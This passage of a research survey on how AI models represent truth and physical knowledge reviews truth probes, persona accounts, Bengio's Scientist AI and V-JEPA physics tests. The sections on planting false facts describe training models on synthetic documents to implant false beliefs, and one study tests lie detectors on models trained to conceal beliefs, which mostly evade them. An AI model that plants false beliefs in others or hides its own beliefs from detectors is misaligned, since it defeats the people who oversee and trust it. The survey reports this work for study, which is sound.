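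Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models did not continue the upward trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think poor captions were responsible. Across 21 language models, scores on a test of general knowledge correlated with text–image agreement at 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions but at 0.66 for careful descriptions written by people. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59, so their length mattered less than whether they described the picture. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with text–image agreement, as one would expect if the models share knowledge of things and not general ability.

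This restores the trend but doesn't address the objection about detail, because Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours. Even then, agreement between text and image models was only a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind.

The most striking evidence for convergence comes from an experiment that changes a model's answer. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words, not including "elephant" or "dog", to fit a rotation that aligns these directions in Llama-3.1-8B, which has processed only text, with those in Qwen3-VL-2B, which also processes images. They then subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result,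 and added it to Qwen's activations for a photograph of a dog. Qwen then answered that the picture showed an elephant. The change affected only the part of the image where they had added it.

Qwen3-VL-2B had learned from text as well as images, so its language training could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with image classifiers that had never processed text, and a rotated word direction raised the score of the right class above almost all the others. But language still influenced these classifiers, because they had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes that people had chosen and named, and those classes divide the visual world much as English nouns do. A network trained only to predict images would be a stricter test. The experiment also used whole categories, such as elephants and dogs, where Koepke and colleagues agree that text and image models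 have most in common.

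## How text-trained models separate true claims from false ones

The Othello networks learned from games in which every recorded move had happened, but ordinary text also contains mistakes, lies, jokes and fiction. A model might predict such text well by learning what each kind of writer tends to say, without tracking who is right. Herrmann and Levinstein argued that a model might still represent truth because doing so would improve its predictions. Researchers have looked for such a representation mostly with probes, as they did for places and colours.

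### Building a truth probe

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple statements that should be easy for a model to classify as true or false. The statements placed cities in countries, translated Spanish words or compared two numbers, and about half were false.

"The Geometry of Truth" describes an experiment to find where Meta's Llama 2 models might store a statement's truth. The researchers gave a model two statements labelled true or false, followed by the unlabelled claim that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced Chicago with Toronto, ran the model again, and copied activations from the second run into the first, one position at a time. Copying the activations at the end of the sentence, including those at the full stop, made the model much more likely to answer "TRUE". The model seems to gather information about the whole statement there.

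Their simplest probe needs only two averages. Let μ₁ be the average activation at that position for true statements and μ₀ the average for false ones. The probe's direction and its estimate for a new statement are

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x))

where x is the new statement's activation, measured from the average of all the statements. If μ₁ = (1, 0.5) and μ₀ = (−1, −0.5), then θ = (2, 1). A statement with x = (0.5, 0) has θ·x = 1, and the probe gives it a probability of 0.73 of being true. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

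The more informative test of a probe uses statements unlike its training data. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish translations. Probes did worse on the smallest model, whose activations grouped statements by superficial features such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were just detecting probable text. They used negated sentences, which are often both true and improbable. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave France the highest probability of any country. Across negated statements about translations, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true from false statements in sets of this kind, so the truth probes must have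 been detecting something other than probability.

They then tested whether the models use this direction, by adding θ to the activations of false statements and seeing how the answers changed. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The size of the effect is

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and adding the direction to false statements raises it to 0.56, the effect is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. The 13-billion-parameter model showed this effect when the direction came from statements about cities and their negations. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97. Logistic regression, a more common kind of probe, classified the statements about equally well, but its direction had an effect of only 0.33 when added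 and 0.52 when subtracted, so an accurate probe can miss much of what the model relies on.

The direction for likely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, which is puzzling because it was a poor guide to truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effects may have arisen because truth and probability were strongly correlated in the translations they used for the test.

### Truth, popularity and authority

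Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2023 that a truth probe might track another property that usually accompanies truth, such as being commonly believed. The test with negated sentences doesn't rule this out, because nearly everyone believes that "Paris is not in Germany", even though the sentence is unusual. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot separate truth from common belief using their statements, which they chose for being uncontroversial.

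Text-trained models can separate popular misconceptions from true claims. In 2021 Stephanie Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people would answer wrongly, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. Larger models of the time generally did worse on it than smaller ones, as one would expect if they had become better at predicting what people say. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes on true and false answers to some of these questions, then shifted a model's activations towards the "true" side while it answered the others. This raised the truthfulness score of one model, Alpaca, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

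So the model contained information that favoured the true answer, even though it often gave the popular one. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the direction represents what most people say. But the direction could still represent what careful sources say, since doctors and encyclopedias also write about watermelon seeds. It would then give the right answer whenever those sources are right.

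It is much harder to test whether a probe tracks truth or only the authority of sources. The test would need a claim that careful sources in the training text got wrong, and that a model could identify as false only from other evidence in that text. For example, a respected historian's date for a battle might conflict with dozens of surviving letters. If a probe classed that date as false, it would be tracking more than the historian's reputation.

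### How text prediction could produce a truth direction

Nobody labels statements as true or false when a model learns to predict text, so it is not obvious why the model would have a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a truth direction helps the model predict text because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, a writer who claims that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat.

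They tested this idea on small transformers trained on pairs of facts, such as "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the pairs, both answers were correct. In the rest, random answers replaced both. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are very many possible answers. A model that ignores the first answer does best to give the correct second answer a probability of 0.8 every time. A model that checks the first answer can be nearly certain of the correct second answer if the first was right, and can spread its probability over all the answers if it was wrong. Checking lowers the average loss on the second answer by

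−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50

nats. With ρ = 0.99, as in the main experiments, the saving is only 0.06, but the networks still learned to make it. They memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps. Only after about 7,500 steps could a linear probe separate true pairs from false ones, and at roughly the same time the networks became less confident after a wrong answer.

A simplified network shows how this can work:

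1. The network retrieves the answer it has memorised for the first subject.
2. It combines this with the answer in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel out. If they differ, a remainder is left.
3. A normalisation step, standard in transformers, divides the activation by its length. A large remainder therefore shrinks everything else, including the signal for the second answer.

Suppose that signal has strength 1 and the rest of the activation is at right angles to it. If the rest has length 0.5, the whole activation has length 1.12, and dividing by that length reduces the signal to 0.89. If the rest has length 3, the whole has length 3.16 and the signal falls to 0.32, so the network's confidence in the second answer is much lower.

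Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, behaved similarly. The correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations towards the average for true statements made the correct answer more probable again. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from one news article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label usually means that the article presents the event as not having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation is labelled false even if the sentence is true, so the result may mainly show that denials cluster.

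Ravfogel and colleagues say that "true" in this account means the answer that usually appears with a subject. If a misconception were more common than the correct answer, the small network would memorise the misconception and treat the correct answer as the error. The experiment therefore explains how a single direction can show, across many subjects, whether a claim matches the most common answer, which may be false.

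### Speakers with different standards of accuracy

A model could do better than repeat the majority view by distinguishing between kinds of writer. In 2024 Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed that training text comes from groups of more and less truthful writers, and that members of each group share recognisable features. They called each cluster of features a persona. A model that infers the persona behind a passage can predict how accurate the next claim will be, even on a new topic.

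Suppose half of all writers are careful and right 95 per cent of the time, and the other half are careless and right 50 per cent of the time. A model that has read nothing by a writer should give the writer's first claim a 0.73 probability of being true. If that claim is true, the probability that the writer is careful rises from 0.5 to 0.66, and the probability that the next claim is true rises to 0.80. If the first claim is false, these probabilities fall to 0.09 and 0.54. Style, vocabulary and place of publication would also help the model estimate how careful the writer is, even before the writer made a claim.

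Joshi and colleagues found that, before a language model began its answer, a probe could predict from the model's activations whether the answer would be truthful. Training a model on true answers to some questions also made it more truthful about unrelated topics, which would be surprising if it had only learned those particular facts. They then trained models on invented arithmetic, in which different speakers gave the same symbols right or wrong meanings. These models carried truthfulness over to new cases when speakers who were right about one symbol tended to be right about others.

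This explanation fits the results on misconceptions well. A model can give the popular answer in the voice of an ordinary speaker while representing what an accurate speaker would say. It can also give more weight to a careful minority than to a careless majority, because accurate writers agree with one another, and with evidence elsewhere in the text, on many subjects. For the larger question of what a system takes to be fact, the explanation's weakness is that a persona is still a kind of speaker. On topics where all the careful writers are wrong, the "accurate speaker" would be wrong too, and the model has been trained on what that speaker would say rather than on what is true.

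Models can also learn more from sources that have proved reliable. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this in a two-stage training experiment. In the first stage, a model read definitions that linked made-up names to famous people, for example that "zqv" means Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random strings of characters. The training text also contained questions and answers about the made-up names. These agreed with the definitions that carried one tag and contradicted those that carried the other.

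In the second stage, the model read definitions of new names, each with one of the same two tags, but no questions and answers. The researchers then asked it about the new names without showing the tags. It did better on names whose definitions had carried the reliable tag, so it had absorbed more from those definitions during training and was not simply choosing between sources when it answered.

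The tags were much clearer than real signs of reliability, which are mixed up with topic and style. "Reliable" also meant consistent with the other training text, so the model learned which sources to rely on by comparing them, as a historian might without having witnessed the events. It would have relied just as much on a source that consistently made the same errors as all the others.

### Planting false facts

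If text is the model's only source, enough false text should be able to change what it treats as factual. Slocum and colleagues tested this with 24 false claims. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true and had a language model turn the description into 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried asserting the claims in the prompt and directly editing the parameters that link a subject to a fact.

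The researchers tested whether a model used a claim in tasks such as designing a smart oven, and whether it held on to the claim when challenged. In one challenge, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. Direct editing mostly failed to produce a coherent belief. Prompted models used the claims in their work but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on the documents usually held on to the claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

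The outcome depended heavily on how plausible the claim was.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Could a specially trained probe pick it out as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | No, in every case |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held | In two cases out of five |
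| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually held | Usually |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Yes |

The probability that the original model assigned to the false claim, relative to the true one, accounted for close to 60 per cent of the variation in most of the results. Training on paraphrases of one description worked as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but much less well when a task depended on the claim only indirectly.

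The probe in the last column was a demanding test. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising recently planted material. They then looked for any direction that separated the false claims from genuine knowledge. The probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the false claims, because the direction it found responded partly to whether text sounded hypothetical or unusual, and the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

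An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same when the claims appeared only in the prompt, even though prompted models often stopped asserting them when challenged. In the prompted models, at least, the probe seems to have detected something closer to "true according to the present text" than to a settled belief, which is a good reason to be cautious about truth probes.

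### When documents declare themselves false

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every invented document, saying that the document had been inserted to make language models believe something false. Some versions of the warning also listed the untrue claims, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened the models' belief in obvious errors but had little or no effect on their belief in plausible claims. Yet when the researchers showed the original model such a document and asked whether the text was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that it was not.

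The training method may explain this. The model had to predict the words after the warning, and no other documents in the new training data gave the correct account without a warning. Storing the claim as fact therefore raised its loss only slightly. In the lake example, by contrast, the text included the writers' opinions and the weather log, so a model could lower its loss by distinguishing the two.

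Slocum and colleagues found a way to keep the model from believing the false claims it was trained on. They trained it on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that the claims were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claims. They suggest that training changed what the model says when playing a role, but not its ordinary answers. This fits the speaker-type explanation, although the same instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in a conversation.

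The models absorbed the claims about equally well whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. Making the documents more consistent with one another helped much more than changing the sources. All the sources in Slocum's documents asserted the same thing, so the new training didn't reward the model for telling them apart. Krasheninnikov's results seem to conflict with this because the tags in those experiments had predicted which definitions would be right.

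### Do the models privately know better?

A model might repeat a planted claim consistently while still representing it internally as false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of this with a Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how an activation in the middle of a network would affect the final output, and translates the activation into the words it pushes the model towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output as a model processed an answer based on a false claim.

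These words came up often in the original model. In a model trained on documents about one false claim, they came up for other false claims but not for that one. So the trained model could still register falsehood, but apparently not for the planted claim. This is better evidence of belief than consistent answers alone, although a model could represent doubt in a way the lens doesn't translate into such words.

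Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to accept whatever claim appeared inside a special tag in its prompt, using documents about thousands of false claims. They then measured how often it acted on a new claim without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the original model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged, the trained model gave up these claims more readily than a model trained on documents about a single claim.

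Other detectors have trouble with models trained to conceal their beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 such models, having confirmed the concealed beliefs from the models' written reasoning. The detectors that relied on activations or answer probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5, but this was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

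Researchers can also look for beliefs in behaviour alone. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a belief from some of a model's outputs and checked how well it predicted the rest. They conclude that describing highly capable models as having beliefs is useful, and that more capable models are generally more predictable in this way. A model's outputs can also be consistent with a planted claim, so this consistency doesn't show that a belief is true or that anything besides text supports it.

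Together, these results show that whether a model learns "p" or only "people say p" depends on the claim. A model that uses a planted temperature in its code and estimates, with no internal sign of doubt, is treating the claim as fact. It does so because the text was consistent. A video predictor trained on thousands of doctored films would presumably make the same kind of mistake, so the weakness is not specific to text. But text makes it easier for one person to produce a large amount of consistent evidence for something that never happened.

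### Bengio's proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who runs the research non-profit LawZero, wants to build the distinction between assertion and fact into training. He described the plan to the podcast 80,000 Hours under the name "Scientist AI". In a talk, Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, gave more detail on the data. The plan has four parts:

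1. Engineers rewrite the training text as statements that are certainly true. A sentence X from a website, or even from a scientific paper, becomes "someone wrote X", with the author, place and date if they are known.
2. A much smaller set of claims takes the form "X is true". These include proven theorems, the outputs of programs and recorded measurements.
3. The model learns to estimate how probable a statement is given others, and to propose unobserved facts that would explain what it has read. When it explains why someone wrote X, it must consider whether X is true, along with other causes such as the writer's intentions.
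4. Users ask about X in the second form, so that the model estimates whether X is true and not whether a person would say it.

Bengio's example is the claim that the Earth is flat. No matter how many people write this, a better explanation is that they share a false belief, because that also fits everything else known about the planet.

A simple calculation shows what the verified statements could contribute. Suppose they reveal that two websites are each right about nine yes-or-no claims in ten. Both sites now assert a new claim that was as likely to be true as false beforehand. If they make their mistakes independently, the probability that it is true is

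0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.988

If one site copies the other, the probability is 0.9. A good predictor would have to work out whether copying had occurred, and ten thousand copied posts should count for hardly more than one.

Bengio's argument that such a system would be honest is theoretical. He argues that its confident claims would become reliable as data and computing power grow without limit. The system might still answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, so he doesn't claim to have solved the problem in his title, eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to reveal everything it knows. For an uncertain matter such as a future accident, the system would make claims about the probability, for example that it lies between 0.9 and 0.95.

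Experiments support parts of Bengio's plan. Krasheninnikov's experiments show that a tag can affect how much a model learns from a statement, and Sutradhar and Roger's show that a model can learn to treat whatever appears inside a tag as true, including claims it has not seen before. Their tag mostly contained falsehoods, though, so the model treated its contents as true because of how it was trained. Slocum's experiments show that a model trained by ordinary text prediction can interpret a warning label correctly and still absorb the claim. Bengio plans to change what the model is trained to predict as well as the labels, so this result raises a concern about his plan but does not refute it.

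The hardest step is generalizing from the verified claims to all the others. Truth and expert opinion mostly agree on theorems and measurements, so a model could fit all of them by learning that "X is true" means "the best experts would assert X". Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore applies here too. Bengio thinks the meaning of such statements is unlikely to drift, but he can't rule it out. He suggests testing whether it still matches an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. That would catch a strange new meaning, but it might miss "the best experts would assert X", since an ordinary model may have learned that meaning too.

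Someone also has to decide which claims count as verified. After the talk, an audience member pointed out that an attacker who knew about the method could try to manipulate the labels. They also asked how anyone would sort true from false in internet data, much of which is not clearly either. Bengio replied that engineers should secure the data collection process, use the second form only when they are sure, and leave the model to infer the rest.

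This answer is reasonable for the internet, which nobody would have to sort, but less satisfactory for the verified set. The instrument or the person recording a measurement can introduce an error, which would do more damage there than on an ordinary website because the model would use it to judge other sources. The set would also leave large gaps. Bengio acknowledges that in history, psychology and questions about what people want, there is usually nothing to go on except what people have said. A website's record on chemistry may reveal little about its reliability on politics. The results of forecasts could fill some of these gaps, since no expert has to certify who eventually won an election or what a price turned out to be, though someone still has to record it correctly.

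## Models trained to predict images, video and physical interaction

Bengio's plan relies on people to turn measurements into sentences. Researchers can skip that step by training a system directly on recordings, most often video. Such a system doesn't have to work out which writers to trust, but its designers have to decide what it should predict about the frames it hasn't seen.

### Pixels or a summary

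The most direct option is to predict pixels, the colour and brightness of every point in the image. A model can instead predict an internal summary, a list of numbers that a network computes from the image. Yann LeCun argued for predicting the summary in a 2022 position paper. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and was chief AI scientist at Meta when researchers there built the V-JEPA models.

Part of his case is that uncertainty is harder to represent for images than for text. A language model can give a separate probability to every token in its vocabulary. Nobody can do this for every possible image, because the number of possible colour images of just 224 by 224 pixels has about 362,500 digits. If a system instead makes a single guess, and training scores it by squared error, the best guess is the average of the possible outcomes. If a ball at a fork rolls left or right equally often, the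 system does best by predicting a half-transparent ball on each side, which never happens.

LeCun also thinks that predicting pixels wastes effort. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. Suppose a ball covers 100 of the 10,000 pixels in a frame, and grass covers the rest. If the grass moves unpredictably, even the best predictor might have a squared error of 0.04 on each grass pixel, or 396 in total. Putting the ball in the wrong place might add 50. A system that learned nothing about the ball would then have a loss only about an eighth higher than one that tracked it perfectly. A summary of the frame can keep the ball's position and leave out the details of the grass.

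Modern video generators mostly avoid the blur because they refine random noise into one sharp video, so LeCun's point about wasted effort is now the stronger one. But details that a system can't predict sometimes matter. For example, the way a coin lands is unpredictable, and it may be all someone wants to know from a video of a coin toss.

### How V-JEPA learns

Predicting a summary creates a problem of its own. If the system produces both the summary and the prediction, it can reduce its error to zero by giving every image the same summary. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA, whose name refers to a "joint-embedding predictive architecture", avoids it by using two copies of the network that produces summaries. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the training, which repeats these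 steps:

1. The program takes a clip of 16 frames, lasting about three seconds, and divides it into 1,568 blocks. Each block is 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long.
2. It hides large areas of the picture for the whole clip.
3. The first encoder turns each visible block into a list of numbers.
4. A predictor receives these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the lists for the hidden blocks.
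5. The second encoder processes the whole clip and produces the lists that serve as targets.
6. The loss is the absolute difference between the predictions and the targets. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

The loss never adjusts the second encoder directly. After each step, its parameters move slightly towards those of the first:

new second encoder = α × old second encoder + (1 − α) × first encoder

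With α = 0.998, the value at the start of training, the second encoder moves 0.2 per cent of the way. The targets therefore change slowly, which makes it harder for the two encoders to end up giving every block the same summary. Even so, Garrido and colleagues ended training before the steps became very small, because the encoders would otherwise have partly collapsed.

For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues increased the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of video. People still influenced what the model learned from, because the researchers selected YouTube scenes that resembled those in existing video collections of human actions and cooking.

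Assran and colleagues then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which included the movements of the robot's arm. Given a picture of a goal, this version, V-JEPA 2-AC, can choose among movements by comparing their predicted results. It used robot arms to pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It is a world model in Sutton's sense, although it learned passively.

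### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring which they look at for longer. Garrido and colleagues adapted this method for V-JEPA. The model receives the first few frames of a video and predicts the summary of the next frames. Its surprise at time t is

surprise(t) = Σ |predicted summary − actual summary|

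where the sum runs over all the numbers in the summary. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.5) and the actual summary is (0.3, 0.1), surprise is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The researchers averaged this over the video and compared two videos that differed in one event, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen still exists when the screen comes down. The model was right if the impossible video had the higher average.

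V-JEPA was right 98 per cent of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, which covers more kinds of event, and 62 per cent on InfLevel, which uses real video; guessing would also score 50 per cent on these. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random parameters. So did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can learn such expectations without inborn knowledge of objects, as the experiments with chicks and neural networks had also suggested.

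The smallest training set contained 128 hours of unique video, and the model trained on it was still right more than 70 per cent of the time on every property tested. But training repeated those hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of viewing. Instructional videos, such as cooking videos, worked best, while a model trained only on short clips of hand movements scored close to chance.

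V-JEPA did well at recognising that objects don't vanish or change shape. It did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, that the clips may be too short, or that a system may need to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

The comparison with language models is somewhat unfair because V-JEPA only needed a larger prediction error on the impossible video, whereas the language models had to identify that video in their answers. Gemini responded with a refusal in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, which counted as mistakes. Language models can usually state that a ball can't pass through a wall, so they failed here mainly because they didn't recognise the event in the video, much as someone blind from birth can know facts about navy blue but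 can't pick out a navy shirt by sight.

In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod argue that some impossible events, such as an object jumping to a new place, also break the usual low-level patterns of natural video. A model could react to the unusual pattern without making any prediction about objects.

### A harder test

Meta's researchers then built *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a test with more realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in it, then either continues or changes direction. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't score well just by favoring one kind of movement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

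| System | What it predicts | Old IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned summary | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned summary | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed image | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Even these low figures for the main set are the best of several runs with different settings. V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the old test did not reflect a general grasp of how objects behave. Limited memory may explain part of the drop, since the videos last about ten seconds and V-JEPA processes only a few seconds at a time. Cosmos complicates LeCun's argument because it scored almost as well as V-JEPA 2 on the old test, even though it predicts a compressed image from which a program can rebuild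 the picture.

Later studies suggest that predicting summaries has even less of an advantage over predicting pixels. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each model's activations to tell possible videos from impossible ones. On IntPhys 2, they counted a scene as correct only if the probe rated both possible videos above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. With their most flexible probe, the first VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, scored 73.9 per cent, compared with 66.0 for V-JEPA 2. On a second test, with more natural videos, V-JEPA led by 95.0 to 91.9. The models' training data differed, so neither result isolates the effect of the prediction target.

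Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found the opposite order on IntPhys 2 with a simpler probe. V-JEPA 2 reached 57.9 per cent, while VideoMAEv2 stayed at chance. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a probe limited to one fixed direction may miss information that a more flexible probe can combine across several moments. But they give little support for a general ranking of models that predict pixels against models that predict summaries.

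### When surprise follows the wrong thing

Hristov and colleagues also tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error is higher when physical laws are broken. They simulated a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, and either stops at the level of the platform or keeps falling. It is physically impossible for the ball to fall through the platform or stop over the gap. In both settings, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, so it was higher for the impossible outcome only in the gap setting.

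They then used a single error threshold to separate possible videos from impossible ones. This threshold classified 81 per cent of the videos with a gap correctly, but only 27 per cent of those with a platform. Many possible videos had a high error for unrelated reasons. In tests with a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, replacing a clip with a single still frame raised the error, and changing the colours throughout the clip lowered it.

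This fits the small differences in the original study. For videos about whether objects continue to exist, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones. A difference this small can be enough to pick out the impossible video from a nearly identical pair, but not to judge most videos on their own. Using the highest surprise in each video instead of the average separated possible from impossible videos better.

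The error can also arise in the wrong part of the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible. For an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by young children, the error in the marked area and the error over the whole picture led to different answers for 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, only the error over the whole picture led to the right answer.

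Other attempts to improve the training data have had limited success so far. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) compared a V-JEPA model trained on video from children's head cameras with V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than ten thousand times as much data. They scored 50 and 52 per cent respectively on IntPhys 2. Both were close to guessing, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of video are equally useful. *Time-JEPA* (2026) added physical measurements recorded over time. Its model scored 57.8 per cent on GRASP, compared with 55.6 for a control model that had further training on video alone.

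### Realistic videos of things that can't happen

A video generator has to produce the next event, which is harder than choosing between two filmed events. In 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real physical events, such as objects colliding, and used several generators to continue the footage. How realistic the generated videos looked was only weakly related to how closely they matched the real footage.

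A controlled experiment by Bingyi Kang and colleagues in 2024 suggests why. They trained video generators on simulated shapes that moved and collided under simple laws. The generators predicted familiar situations almost perfectly but failed when a speed or size fell outside the range in the training videos. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, and colour affected the match more than shape did. When the researchers gave an object a colour that had gone with a different shape in training, the object could change into that shape.

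Newer generators still have this weakness. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) used one program to write questions about what a video should contain and another to answer them. OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects, but only 0.69 and 0.68 for physics. The exact figures are uncertain because the automatic physics scores correlated at only 0.48 with people's ratings.

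*Physion-Eval* (2026) relied on human experts instead. They found at least one physical error in 83.3 per cent of the videos that five leading generators produced from an outside viewpoint, and in 93.5 per cent of those from the viewpoint of the person acting. These figures look much worse than the scores for Sora 2 and Veo 3 partly because a single error counts against a whole video. If each video had five independent opportunities for error, and the generator avoided each error 69 per cent of the time, 84 per cent of its videos would contain at least one. Both tests used scenes chosen to involve physics, so they don't measure how often ordinary videos contain errors.

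Human judges can miss errors too. *PhyGround* (2026) tested eight generators and asked judges about particular physical laws, because people may mistake a video that looks plausible for one that obeys the relevant law. *PhysicsMind* (2026) compared answering questions with generating motion, and found that models were much better at saying which side of a balance was heavier than at generating a video in which the balance settled correctly.

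Some of these errors might be forced guesses, like a false birthday, but uncertainty can't explain objects that merge or vanish, because those outcomes are impossible. False testimony can't explain them either, because the camera recorded the falling objects directly. Like the transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law, these systems can fit accurate records of events with rules that work only near the training examples.

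### Adding images to language

Most of the video models discussed so far process little or no language, so they can't show what images add to text. Xu and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 couldn't isolate this either. Smaller experiments can, because researchers can train two similar models on the same text and give images to only one of them.

In 2023 Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas trained several kinds of model on different amounts of text, with and without images. They tested what the models had learned about individual words, including which words people consider similar and what features the named things have. Images helped almost exclusively when there was little text. With more text, the benefit shrank, and it sometimes disappeared once a model could make full use of the words around each word. Models that relied mainly on images learned different things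 about words from those that relied mainly on text, which shows that the images did contain different information. But the methods available at the time were poor at combining the two.

Images don't reliably help language models even when text is scarce, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the early teens. In 2024 it added a track for models that also learn from images, and no entry in that track beat the organisers' own models. This shows that the entrants found images hard to use, but it isn't a controlled test of whether images help. For an earlier round, Theodor Amariucai and Alex Warstadt varied the amounts of text and images separately. Images neither harmed nor consistently improved their models' command of language.

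A model needs images to link words to the appearance of the things they name. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They took about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video. They trained a network to give a frame and an utterance similar representations if they came from the same moment, and different ones if they didn't.

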